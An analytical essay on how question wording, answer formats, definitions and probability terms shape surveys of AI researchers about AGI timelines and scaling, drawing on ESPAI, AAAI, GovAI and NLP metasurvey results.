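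A doctorate doesn't necessarily protect against this effect. The 4-to-11-point gaps among better-educated Americans are a fair starting guess for AI researchers, and subtracting them from the 57% would give 46% to 53%. This assumes the effect is about as large for a question about AGI as for one about women in politics, which is quite uncertain. Still, an effect of ordinary size could turn a narrow majority into an even split or a narrow minority.

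### Naming the quantity instead

Saris and colleagues compared agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the public. In the main questionnaire, everyone answered an item-specific question about how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, with answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, the interviewers gave random thirds of the sample different versions of this and some other questions. One group read that doctors "usually" do this, and another that they "rarely" do, with five answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

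Those two statements are not exact opposites. Someone who thinks doctors discuss treatments half the time should reject both, so comparing the agreement rates would give a muddy test of acquiescence. Saris and colleagues did something more elaborate. They treated each answer Y as a mixture of the opinion they wanted to measure, F, the respondent's habits in using that kind of scale, M, and random error, e:

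Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

T is the part of the answer that would repeat if the same person answered the same question again. With everything on a common scale, h² is the reliability, the share of the variation in answers that isn't random. v² is the validity, the share of the variation in T that comes from people's opinions and not their answering habits. Multiplying the two gives the "quality" of a question, the share of all the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions. The table gives the average quality across countries, where 1 is the best possible score.

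| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree-disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treating patients as equals and discussing treatment | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.20 with "rarely", 0.37–0.40 with "usually" |
| Doctors keeping the whole truth from patients | 14 | 0.21 | 0.20 with "rarely", 0.48 with "usually" |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64, on a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" |
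| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The item-specific versions did much better than the agree-disagree versions on every question except the one about doctors keeping the truth from patients. Offering more answer choices didn't help the agree-disagree format. In questions about the effects of immigration, a five-point agreement scale scored 0.44 to 0.47, while an eleven-point one scored only 0.21 to 0.32. Most of the loss in the immigration experiments came from low validity, which means that people had personal habits in using the agreement scale and carried them from one question to the next.

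Such habits can make unrelated opinions look related. Two of the five-point questions on how many immigrants to admit had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.92 and validities of 0.65 and 0.55. If the opinions behind them were unrelated, the answers would still correlate at about 0.33, only because the same people used the scale in the same way both times.

The European results are strong evidence that agreement scales blur differences between people, but much weaker evidence that they inflate the percentage who agree. The measure of quality depends on how answers vary from person to person. If the wording moved every respondent one step towards "agree", their positions relative to each other would stay the same, and so would the quality score.

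### Results that favour the old format

The doctors-and-truth question is an important exception. Saris and colleagues think its quality was so low because people don't know what doctors hold back from them. Naming the quantity in the answers can't give respondents information they lack, and on this question the agree-disagree version with "usually" even did better. Questions about AGI may well have the same problem, since an expert who has no idea how far current methods will go gains little from being able to answer "moderately far".

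Belgium's results were also odd in the experiment on people's own jobs. The agree-or-disagree statements scored about 0.9 there and the item-specific questions about 0.5, while in the other countries the statements almost always did worse. Saris and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons from the 1960s to the 1990s that had mixed results, many of them without significance tests.

The 2010 study's results have nevertheless persuaded many survey designers. A review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, lists several studies in which item-specific scales gave better measurement. However, three of the four people who wrote the 2010 study also wrote or co-wrote others on the list, so the results are less independent than their number suggests. The American National Election Study has rewritten some of its questions in the item-specific form. Lelkes and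 Weiss (2015) compared the validity and reliability of the two formats in *Much ado about acquiescence* and thought the worry was overdone.

Questions that ask people to choose from a list can also bias answers, because people who hear the list read aloud may favour the last option. In *Acquiescence and recency response-order effects in interview surveys*, McClendon (1991) tested for both this effect and acquiescence in the same telephone survey. Online surveys of AI researchers show the options on a screen, where the order may have a different effect, so randomising it is a simple precaution.

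### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael and colleagues chose agreement statements because they wanted to measure opinion on live controversies, and in 2022 people were arguing about claims. They wrote a long list of possible questions, voted on which to keep, and tested the survey on about 26 people, asking them, among other things, whether any question seemed leading. The final version had 32 statements and took about 20 minutes.

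Michael and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral answer and told people to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" even if they had only a slight preference. People who couldn't choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they weren't informed enough, or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages exclude those answers.

Forcing people to lean stops them from using the midpoint to avoid thinking, but it also makes a headline figure look firmer than it is. 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, but only 7% chose the full "agree", so more than three-quarters of that group were merely leaning. The 57% on AGI likewise combines people who were convinced with people who leaned slightly. It also leaves out respondents who didn't take a side, who made up fewer than 20% on every statement. If they made up 10%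 on the AGI statement, 51% of all respondents agreed with it, and if they made up close to 20%, about 46% did.

A tendency to agree matters most for people who are torn. Without a neutral option, they have to choose a side, and satisficing would lead them to agree. Michael and colleagues gave every respondent the same version of each statement, so their data can't directly show how many people this affected. But the rest of the survey limits how large the problem can be.

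Only 17% agreed that scaling could solve practically any important NLP problem, which gives the best limit on c. People who agree with everything must be among that 17%, so c is at most 0.17. For the AGI statement, c = 0.17 gives t = (0.57 − 0.17)/0.83, or 48%. On this model, between 48% and 57% of discriminating respondents believed the AGI claim. The model doesn't account for people who agree only when they are unsure, and there may have been more of them on AGI than on scaling, where the word "any" makes disagreement easy.

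The correlations between answers support the same conclusion. Researchers who agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language tended to disagree that explicit linguistic structure will be necessary, with a correlation of −0.38. If they had used the agreement scale as the Europeans did for the questions on immigration, their answering habits would have raised every correlation. With the reliabilities and validities above, even two perfectly opposed opinions would give a correlation of only about −0.17. The comparison is rough, since the two NLP statements were in different parts of the survey, where answering habits may carry over less. Still, these respondents were clearly reading the statements and not just agreeing with each one.

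Their 17% agreement on scaling therefore looks like solid evidence that most respondents rejected the statement as worded. But the statement was so extreme that a researcher who expected scaling to solve 95% of important problems had to disagree, as did one who expected it to solve none. The result doesn't show that 83% thought further scaling would achieve little. AAAI's later question on scaling used likelihood labels instead, which avoids part of the problem.

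### What the predictions add

After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked people to predict what share of respondents would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. On scaling, the average prediction was 47%, almost three times the actual share and the largest prediction error in the survey. On AGI, the predictions roughly matched the answers.

The predictions are a useful second measurement because a person who tends to agree with statements may not expect others to do the same. If acquiescence were common and respondents didn't allow for it when predicting, agreement should usually come out higher than predicted. It did for most of the statements where Michael and colleagues found a large gap. For instance, 82% agreed that NLP should draw more on neighbouring fields, against a prediction of 53%, and 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmarks, against 65%.

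Uncertainty about colleagues' views can explain most of these cases. People who are unsure guess near the middle, so they guess too low for popular views and too high for unpopular ones. Statements with about 50% agreement are a better test of acquiescence, because a guess near the middle should be right. Half of respondents agreed that linguistic structure will be necessary, and 50% agreed that most research on building explainable models is on the wrong track. The average predictions were lower, by at least 12 points for linguistic structure and 14 for explainable models. On whether language models can understand language, 51% agreed and the average prediction was 49%. Acquiescence could account for the first two gaps, but it should also have raised agreement with the third statement. More likely, researchers misjudged their colleagues on some subjects and not on others.

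Michael and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that vague wording should affect answers and predictions equally. That is reasonable for vagueness, but an urge to agree affects only a person's own answers. They also suggest that people may answer partly to signal which camp they belong to, so that "agree" on scaling means something like "I am on the side of scale". If so, the 47% prediction may reflect how loud that camp was in 2022 more than how many people were in it. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their predictions made the largest average errors.

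### One statement, three ways

The wording of the AGI statement, slightly shortened here, could have been different without changing the subject:

| Form | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Recent progress in large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI. | Agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree |
| Reversed | Recent progress in large-scale modelling has done little to bring AGI closer. | The same four |
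| Item-specific | How much closer to AGI, if at all, has recent progress in large-scale modelling brought the field? | No closer, slightly closer, moderately closer, much closer |

A split ballot of the original and reversed versions would estimate c, provided that few people would reject both, but it would not measure opinion well. Saris and colleagues warn against averaging opposite statements to cancel acquiescence, since this puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. They also found that questions with "rarely" were less reliable than those with "usually", probably because people make mistakes when rejecting a negative claim.

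The item-specific version doesn't ask respondents to agree with a statement, and it makes the organiser show which answers count as "significant". Suppose that 15% answered "no closer", 30% "slightly", 35% "moderately" and 20% "much closer". An organiser who counted only "much closer" as significant would report 20%, and one who also counted "moderately" would report 55%. Respondents to the original statement each decide for themselves what counts as significant, so the published percentage mixes their views about AI with their interpretations of the word. The new version still leaves AGI undefined, which a full redesign would also have to address.

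### When nearly everyone agrees

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked experts about 50 possible safety practices for companies trying to build AGI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports answers from 51 of the 92 people invited. Respondents answered on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option, so nobody had to take a side. On average, 85.2% agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings.

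Every statement was a recommendation that the companies do something, or at least consider it. None was reversed, so a respondent who agreed with everything would give the same answers as a committed advocate of safety rules. But there are also ordinary reasons to expect high agreement. The organisers chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and took the practices largely from published proposals and from what the companies already did or planned to do. Specialists had therefore already filtered the ideas, which should make other specialists more likely to agree with them.

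Respondents didn't agree blindly, either. More than a quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, methods for managing risk across a whole organisation. Support also varied widely between practices. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment scored 1.9, while notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model scored 0.4. The ranking of practices is therefore informative even if the overall level of agreement is too high.

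The GovAI team suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and called this "a feature, not a bug" because the result identified principles that others could turn into detailed rules. They also suspected that overly general wording had lowered support for particular ways of releasing models, since the right way depends on circumstances. Both effects could be real, so it is hard to say how 90% agreement with a statement would change if the statement were more specific.

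The statements also mentioned no costs. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should have outside experts audit their models. An item-specific question could have asked how long a company should delay a release for such an audit, from not at all to more than six months. Two people who strongly agreed with the original statement might choose opposite ends of that scale, and a regulator drafting a rule would need to know how long a delay each supported.

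## What respondents take "AGI" and "scaling up" to mean

In AAAI's March 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They chose from a scale of likelihood, so a habit of saying yes can't explain the figure. But respondents could read "AGI", "scaling up" and "current AI approaches" in several ways, and an answer can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on the reading. The survey is fairly good evidence that most respondents doubted that bigger versions of early 2025 systems would be enough to produce AGI, and only weak evidence for the more specific claims that journalists drew from it.

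### One sentence on page 66

AAAI's report gives the 76% result in one sentence of its chapter on AGI. That sentence quotes only the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" from the question, along with the two answers that make up the 76%. It doesn't define AGI, set a date or give the number of people who answered. The report has no appendix with the questionnaire, so readers can't look up what respondents saw.

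Respondents would have needed a definition, because AI researchers don't share one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists what AGI is among the points on which researchers disagree. Peter Norvig of Google, who contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI, co-wrote a 2023 essay arguing that the language models of the time were already AGI. *Position* (2023), which proposes levels of AGI, cites the essay as one end of the range of expert opinion. By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) splits general intelligence into ten abilities, adapts tests designed for people, and scores GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 27% of AGI. Respondents who shared Norvig's view would have found AAAI's question odd, because they would have believed that scaling up had already produced AGI.

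### How many people answered

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, who chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of robots and other systems that act in the physical world. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, Brooks says that 36% answered the questions on that topic and warns that they were self-selected. Nearly all the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are consistent with 160 respondents, about a third of the sample. For example, 58.75% would be 94 people and 49.38% would be 79.

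If between 31% and 55% of the 475 respondents answered the AGI questions, that would be 147 to 261 people. The 76% would then represent 112 to 198 researchers, rather than the 361 implied by a base of 475. The standard error would be 3.5 points with 147 people, compared with 2 points with 475, which is too small to put the majority in doubt in either case.

Self-selection matters more, and it is hard to guess which way it skews the results. The AGI questions may have attracted people who work towards AGI, or people tired of hearing about it. The membership is itself a selected group, in which academics outnumbered corporate researchers by more than three to one. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies betting on them. If so,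 a survey of academics would find more doubt about scaling than a survey of the whole field.

### One belief, three answers

The wording that AAAI quotes leaves at least four things for the respondent to settle:

| Wording | A reading that makes success more likely | A reading that makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| "current AI approaches" | Everything in use, including reasoning models, reinforcement learning and agents | Language models trained to predict text |
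| "scaling up" | More computing power and data, plus the improvements engineers make along the way | The same design made bigger, with no new ideas |
| "AGI" | As good as a typical person at most tasks | Better than the best people at everything, physical work included |
| No date | Ever | Within a decade or so |

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. These language models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They were a few months old when the survey results appeared. AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions them as research that tries to fix the weaknesses of pre-trained models, alongside hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. A respondent who thought of reasoning models as research would have left them out of "current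 approaches". But companies were already selling them, and they get better results partly by using more computing power on each question, which looks a lot like scaling.

The term "new ideas" is similarly ambiguous. Whenever companies make a model ten times bigger, they also change its design, data and training method, and a researcher could call the whole process scaling up or call each change a new idea.

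A hypothetical researcher might think there is a 10% chance that bigger text-predicting models alone will reach AGI, a 35% chance if reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents are added, and a 65% chance if the field also produces new ideas of the size it has produced every few years. Depending on how she reads the question, she will answer "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "likely", even though her view of AI stays the same. In the terms of the different-events view, the wording leaves her to choose E, the event she is judging.

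It also means that no future event would clearly settle the question. If a descendant of today's agents met everyone's definition of AGI, the 76% could say it had needed reinforcement learning and much else beyond scaling, while the other 24% could say all of this was under way by early 2025.

### From "approaches" to "neural networks"

The rewording started with AAAI. It reports the 76% and, in the same sentence, concludes that the result suggests doubts about whether current machine learning "paradigms" are sufficient for general intelligence. But a researcher who expects a new kind of neural network to reach AGI would doubt scaling but not the paradigm.

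Journalists then interpreted the wording in different ways. TechSpot took scaling up to mean adding computing power and data to current models, which is a sensible reading but only one of those in the table above. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models" and gave 475 as the number of respondents the result was based on. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, made the same replacement.

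This change is less serious than it looks. Language models are one of the current approaches, so anyone who thinks that scaling up all of them together is unlikely to produce AGI must think the same of language models alone. Respondents would probably have expressed even more doubt if asked only about language models. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), an AFP story, used the result to support Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that just scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. The result does support him, although "unlikely" is weaker than his "not going to".

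Even if scaling is unlikely to be enough for AGI, it doesn't follow that scaling is a "dead end". That phrase appears in the headlines of Live Science's article and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, although Landymore's text keeps close to AAAI's wording. An approach that can't reach AGI on its own may still be the best way to make most of the progress towards it. Many of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 seem to have thought so, since far more of them saw large-scale modelling as a significant step towards AGI than expected scaling to be enough.

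The largest change came in November 2025, in a *Nature* feature that Scientific American reprinted as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* The feature reported that AAAI had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, that the vast majority said no, and that most said a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be needed. This account seems to combine two questions. In the survey's reasoning section, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning, rather than AGI, would require, and 61.8% put it at 50% or more. Only about 55% of the sample answered that section, so the "most" who wanted a heavy dose of symbolic AI were about 34% of all respondents.

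Barfield also wrote that respondents "agreed" that scaling up was unlikely to work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate large survey, describes the AAAI result with the same word. "Agreed" suggests an agree/disagree question, a format that inflates agreement and that AAAI avoided here. Like the 76% figure, it also combines respondents who thought success unlikely with those who thought it very unlikely.

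Another figure from the survey shows how easily readers supply a meaning. Live Science reported that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality, and gave the slowing gains from scaling as one reason. Only 36% of respondents answered the questions on hype, so the 79% is about 135 people. They rejected the statement that current perception matches reality, which someone who thinks the public underrates AI would also reject. Most of them probably did mean that perceptions are inflated, since 74% said in answer to a different question that hype drives the direction of research.

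### Four definitions side by side

Organisers who do define their target have tried several ways:

| | Range of work | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not mentioned |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | Better than human workers, without help | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI, LEAP's spring 2026 wave | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times that of human labour |
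| General AI, Metaculus | Four tests: a long conversation with human judges, assembling a complex model car, a broad exam and programming problems | A pass on each | Not mentioned |

Müller and Bostrom had trouble with their definition from the start. One expert wrote to them about being unable to say what a typical human is. They later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. These are quite different targets, since a few very common jobs employ a large part of the workforce.

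Their respondents raised further problems in free-text comments, later published as *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the website of one of the conferences surveyed, PT-AI (Philosophy and Theory of AI). One asked whether a system built for a single profession would count, or whether it had to learn professions as people do. If purpose-built systems counted, this respondent thought AI might already have reached the target. The same person pointed out that the answer depends on how finely one divides work, because "scientist" can be one profession or hundreds. J. Mark Bishop could imagine separate machines matching people in separate fields by some year, but not one machine matching them in all fields. Rolf Pfeifer didn't know what "most human professions" meant, and expected the professions to have changed completely by the time such a machine existed.

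LEAP's definition addresses several of these complaints. It replaces "most" with a percentage and ties the standard to how people performed in 2025, which addresses Pfeifer's complaint. It requires one system that is good at every occupation on the list, which addresses Bishop's. It also excludes physical work, so respondents don't have to decide whether jobs like plumbing count. Someone still has to judge whether a system qualifies, and the organisers left that to a majority of the panel.

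The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results defines AGI differently from the question its panel answered. A footnote to the summary dates AGI to the first year a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard than the question's 90th percentile, leaves "vast majority" undefined and omits the limit on cost. A journalist who copied the footnote would attach the panel's 2050 date to a definition the panel wasn't asked about.

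Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids vague terms by defining general AI with four tests. Its forecasters don't need to agree on what intelligence is, only on whether a system passed. But a system could pass all four tests and still be bad at most jobs, or do most jobs well and fail the test involving a model car. Some forecasters may also respond to the label "general AI" and pay little attention to the tests, in which case the precision is lost.

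### How far the definition moves the date

The best way to see how a definition affects answers is to ask the same people about several definitions. Müller and Bostrom describe a small survey that did this, by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, with 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* reports that Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, used Müller and Bostrom's definition in early 2017 with 849 other people, so the results of those two surveys can also be compared.

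| Respondents | Target | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 conference | Pass a school exam for nine-year-olds | 2030 |
| The same people | Pass a Turing test, by conversing as a human would | 2040 |
| The same people | Do Nobel Prize-level research | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh's AI experts | The same | 2061 |
| Walsh's robotics experts | The same | 2065 |
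| Walsh's non-experts | The same | 2039 |

The conference-goers' dates get 15 years later as the target gets harder, as one would expect. With only 21 respondents, all enthusiasts, the size of the change isn't very reliable, but the order suggests that they paid attention to the definitions. The other rows show differences at least as large with no change in the definition. Walsh's AI experts gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, and his non-experts gave one 22 years earlier than his AI experts.

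A harder definition doesn't always come with a later date, either. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) would also meet LEAP's standard for AGI, apart from its requirement that the system be commercially available. So HLMI should arrive at about the same time as LEAP's AGI or later. Yet ESPAI's respondents gave 2047 for HLMI in 2023, while the median LEAP expert in 2026 gave 2050 for AGI, assuming the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Without that assumption, the panel's 50% date is later, at about 2057 by linear interpolation between its median and 75% point.

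The difference in definitions can't explain a gap in that direction. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists, and its members were forecasting when their fellow panelists would accept that AGI had arrived, which may be later than its actual arrival. LEAP's superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median forecast of 2047 on the same question, so background made only a small difference within that survey.

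Definitions can have a large effect on whether respondents think general AI is possible at all. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the field, the organisers asked when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 said never. When Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, only 7 of their 170 respondents ticked "never" for the year of a 50% chance. The two groups were different, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the share who answered "never". Asking about every aspect of intelligence invites people to think about consciousness and creativity, rather than the output they might consider when asked about professions. Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on behaviour partly because they expected the idea of human-level intelligence to provoke resistance.

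### What "unlikely" means

After interpreting the AAAI question, respondents still had to choose a word for a probability. One of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have welcomed that, having found it very difficult to pick single numbers instead of terms such as "high" and "very high". Words are easier to give because they are less precise, but this also makes the answers harder to combine.

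The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have measured this using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns a numerical range to each of its probability terms. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. The researchers showed people sentences from the reports and asked what probability each conveyed. Estimates varied widely and were usually closer to 50% than the panel intended. They were also related to people's prior views about climate change. In a later study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, printing the range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

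Those experiments tested people who read the words, not people who chose them. But a researcher who ticks "unlikely" has to express a belief on the same vague scale, and the reader of the survey then has to guess what probability the researcher meant. If everyone in AAAI's 76% ticked "unlikely" and meant about 30%, and the remaining 24% averaged 60%, the average probability that scaling up leads to AGI would be 0.76 × 30 + 0.24 × 60, or 37%. If everyone in the 76% instead ticked "very unlikely" and meant 5%, and the rest averaged 50%, it would be 16%. Either set of answers would produce the published 76%, but a company or government might well prepare for a 37% chance and be tempted to neglect a 16% one.

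Publishing the two answers separately would narrow that range, and printing percentages beside the labels, as ESPAI does for some questions, would narrow it further. Neither change would reduce disagreement about what counts as scaling.

### Does a definition help?

Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested what happens when interviewers are allowed to explain the terms in survey questions. They asked people questions from official American surveys about fictional situations, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. One question asked whether a person had bought household furniture. When the purchase was obviously furniture, nearly everyone answered correctly, with or without help. When it was a borderline case, such as a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes, letting interviewers explain the definition raised the share of correct answers from under a third to more than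 four-fifths. Interviews with explanations took much longer.

Survey definitions matter most for borderline cases, and nearly everything about the path to AGI is borderline. In AAAI's question, for example, researchers who know what "scaling up" usually means may still disagree about whether a reasoning model counts.

Survey statisticians can decide that a lamp isn't furniture, which makes one answer correct, but no authority can settle what counts as AGI. A definition therefore only makes respondents judge the same thing, which might not be what readers care about. A long definition also takes effort to keep in mind. The odd order of the ESPAI and LEAP dates would be less surprising if some respondents had skimmed their survey's definition and answered about "human-level AI" in general.

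### What a loose question can measure

The best defence of AAAI's wording is that if people fall back on a general impression anyway, an organiser may as well ask for it. Researchers argue about scaling all the time without defining it, and an answer in those terms may fairly summarise which side they find more convincing.

O'Donovan and colleagues provide some support for this. In the summer of 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers whether they agreed that AGI "is inevitable". They didn't define AGI, and they say the answers therefore depend on how each person understood the term. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. These answers fitted with what the same people wrote when asked what most worried them about AI. Hype was named by 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed. Existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values worried 5% of those who agreed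 and 1% of those who didn't. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These patterns wouldn't appear if "AGI" meant something random to each respondent.

They do fit another interpretation, in which respondents react to the term "AGI" itself. People who dislike the talk about AGI would disagree with a sentence that contains the term, whatever they expect machines to be able to do. If so, the question is a good measure of attitudes to the debate but a poor measure of what respondents forecast.

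AAAI's 76% is so large that loose wording is less likely to have created the majority. For the doubters to become a minority, more than a third of them would have to change their answers under a different reading of the question. That could happen if many of them, like the invented researcher above, had taken the narrowest reading. But only 17% of NLP researchers endorsed the strong claim about scaling in 2022, and most people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning wanted a large symbolic component. The last result is less surprising given AAAI's long tradition of symbolic research. Still, across two surveys and three wordings, most respondents doubted that size alone is enough.

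We can infer little from that doubt about whether AGI is coming. A researcher who gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI would be among the 76% who doubt it will. If she also sees a 50% chance that new ideas will close the gap within twenty years should scaling fall short, her total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. She could therefore tell AAAI that scaling up is unlikely to yield AGI and still think AGI is more likely than not within twenty years. AAAI would have had to ask how likely the new ideas are to distinguish her from a colleague who expects neither scaling nor new ideas to produce AGI.

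## Tasks or occupations, fixed years or fixed probabilities

ESPAI contains two randomised wording experiments on general AI, and its organisers have published results from both for 2016, 2022 and 2023. One compares asking about tasks with asking about occupations. The other compares asking for probabilities at fixed years with asking for years at fixed probabilities. In 2023, switching from tasks to occupations moved the forecast by 69 years, and switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities moved it by 17. Changing how analysts average the answers moves the 50% date by only a few years, but it can move the dates for low and high probabilities much further.

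### Every task, or every occupation

One random group of respondents reads that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other group reads that an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and that full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Both groups are told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The FAOL text at one point calls an occupation "the task", so the organisers presumably saw little difference between tasks and occupations.

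| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| People asked about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People asked about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. Its 2016 sample sizes include answers that the analysts later removed. The 2025 journal version gives the year 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey.

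If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents in all three surveys forecast it more than sixty years later.

A few extreme answers can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw 2023 answers from people who filled in years. The median answer for when there would be a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. About 85% of the HLMI group answered 50 years or less, so an answer of 70 years would have been unusually late among them.

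### Why occupations come out later

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. Besides referring to occupations instead of tasks, the FAOL question differs from the HLMI question in two ways. It lacks the HLMI instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". It also comes after respondents have given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation of their own choice that they expect to be among the last automated.

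The disruption instruction is the easiest of these to test with arithmetic. FAOL respondents were free to allow for a war or another catastrophe that stops research. Let F be the chance of HLMI by some date if science continues, and q the chance that a disruption stops progress before then. If the instruction were the only difference, the chance of FAOL by that date would be (1 − q)F. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031. The FAOL curve doesn't reach 10% until 2037, when F must be at least 20%. So q would have to be at least one half, which means AI researchers would have to see at least an even chance of a science-stopping catastrophe within 14 years of the survey. Some respondents may have allowed for disruption, but it can hardly account for most of the gap.

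The earlier questions about particular jobs are a more promising explanation. The date for "every task" is when the last task is automated, but a respondent in a hurry may picture typical tasks and answer for those. A FAOL respondent has just had to name one of the last jobs to be automated. If she gave that job 80 years, she can't give 50 years for all jobs without contradicting herself. On the construction view, the organisers have also given her five considerations, including at least one job she picked because it would be hard to automate.

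This can't be the full explanation, though, because a gap appears even for a single occupation. Grace and colleagues also broke down the 2016 survey's dates for particular jobs by where respondents had been undergraduates. The North American group expected HLMI in 74 years and the automation of AI researchers in 124, while the Asian group expected them in 30 and 109. "Every task" should include everything an AI researcher does, so HLMI should not come first. These respondents also gave the AI researcher date before they reached the question about all occupations. The regional groups were small, since only 97 people got the occupation questions that year, but a 79-year difference in the wrong direction is hard to attribute to noise alone.

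Respondents may also have been thinking of different events when asked about tasks and about occupations. While testing the questions, the organisers got the impression that some people might count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. The 2023 answers don't fit that idea well. When FAOL respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these are mostly desk jobs. Another group gave dates for 39 specific tasks, and the slowest physical one, wiring a new house, was put at 17 years, compared with 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

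The organisers' other suspicion, which seems more plausible, is that people read FAOL as a question about adoption despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, and a researcher could expect machines to do all of her research tasks decades before universities stop hiring researchers. People may also take a "task" to be something short and well specified, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing and taking the blame when it goes wrong. Either reading would explain why the job of AI researcher came out so late in 2016, and would mean that respondents gave sensible answers to a slightly different question from the printed one.

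The remaining explanation is a framing effect, in which respondents have the same event in mind but answer differently when asked about occupations instead of tasks. A third ESPAI estimate helps a little in assessing this. The organisers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, an area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Each projection assumes a constant pace in a single area, so it needn't match a forecast for all human work, but the comparison does make the FAOL date look like the outlier.

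The most likely explanation, on this evidence, is a combination of three effects. Words like "occupation" and "labor" make people think about employment, the earlier questions then direct their attention to the hardest jobs, and the disruption instruction has a small additional effect.

### The missing experiment

Repeating the same survey would not settle this, because the noun ("tasks" or "occupations"), the instruction and the preceding questions have always changed together. The organisers would have to vary them separately. They would need eight versions, using either noun, with or without the instruction, and with or without the questions on particular jobs, and would give each respondent one at random.

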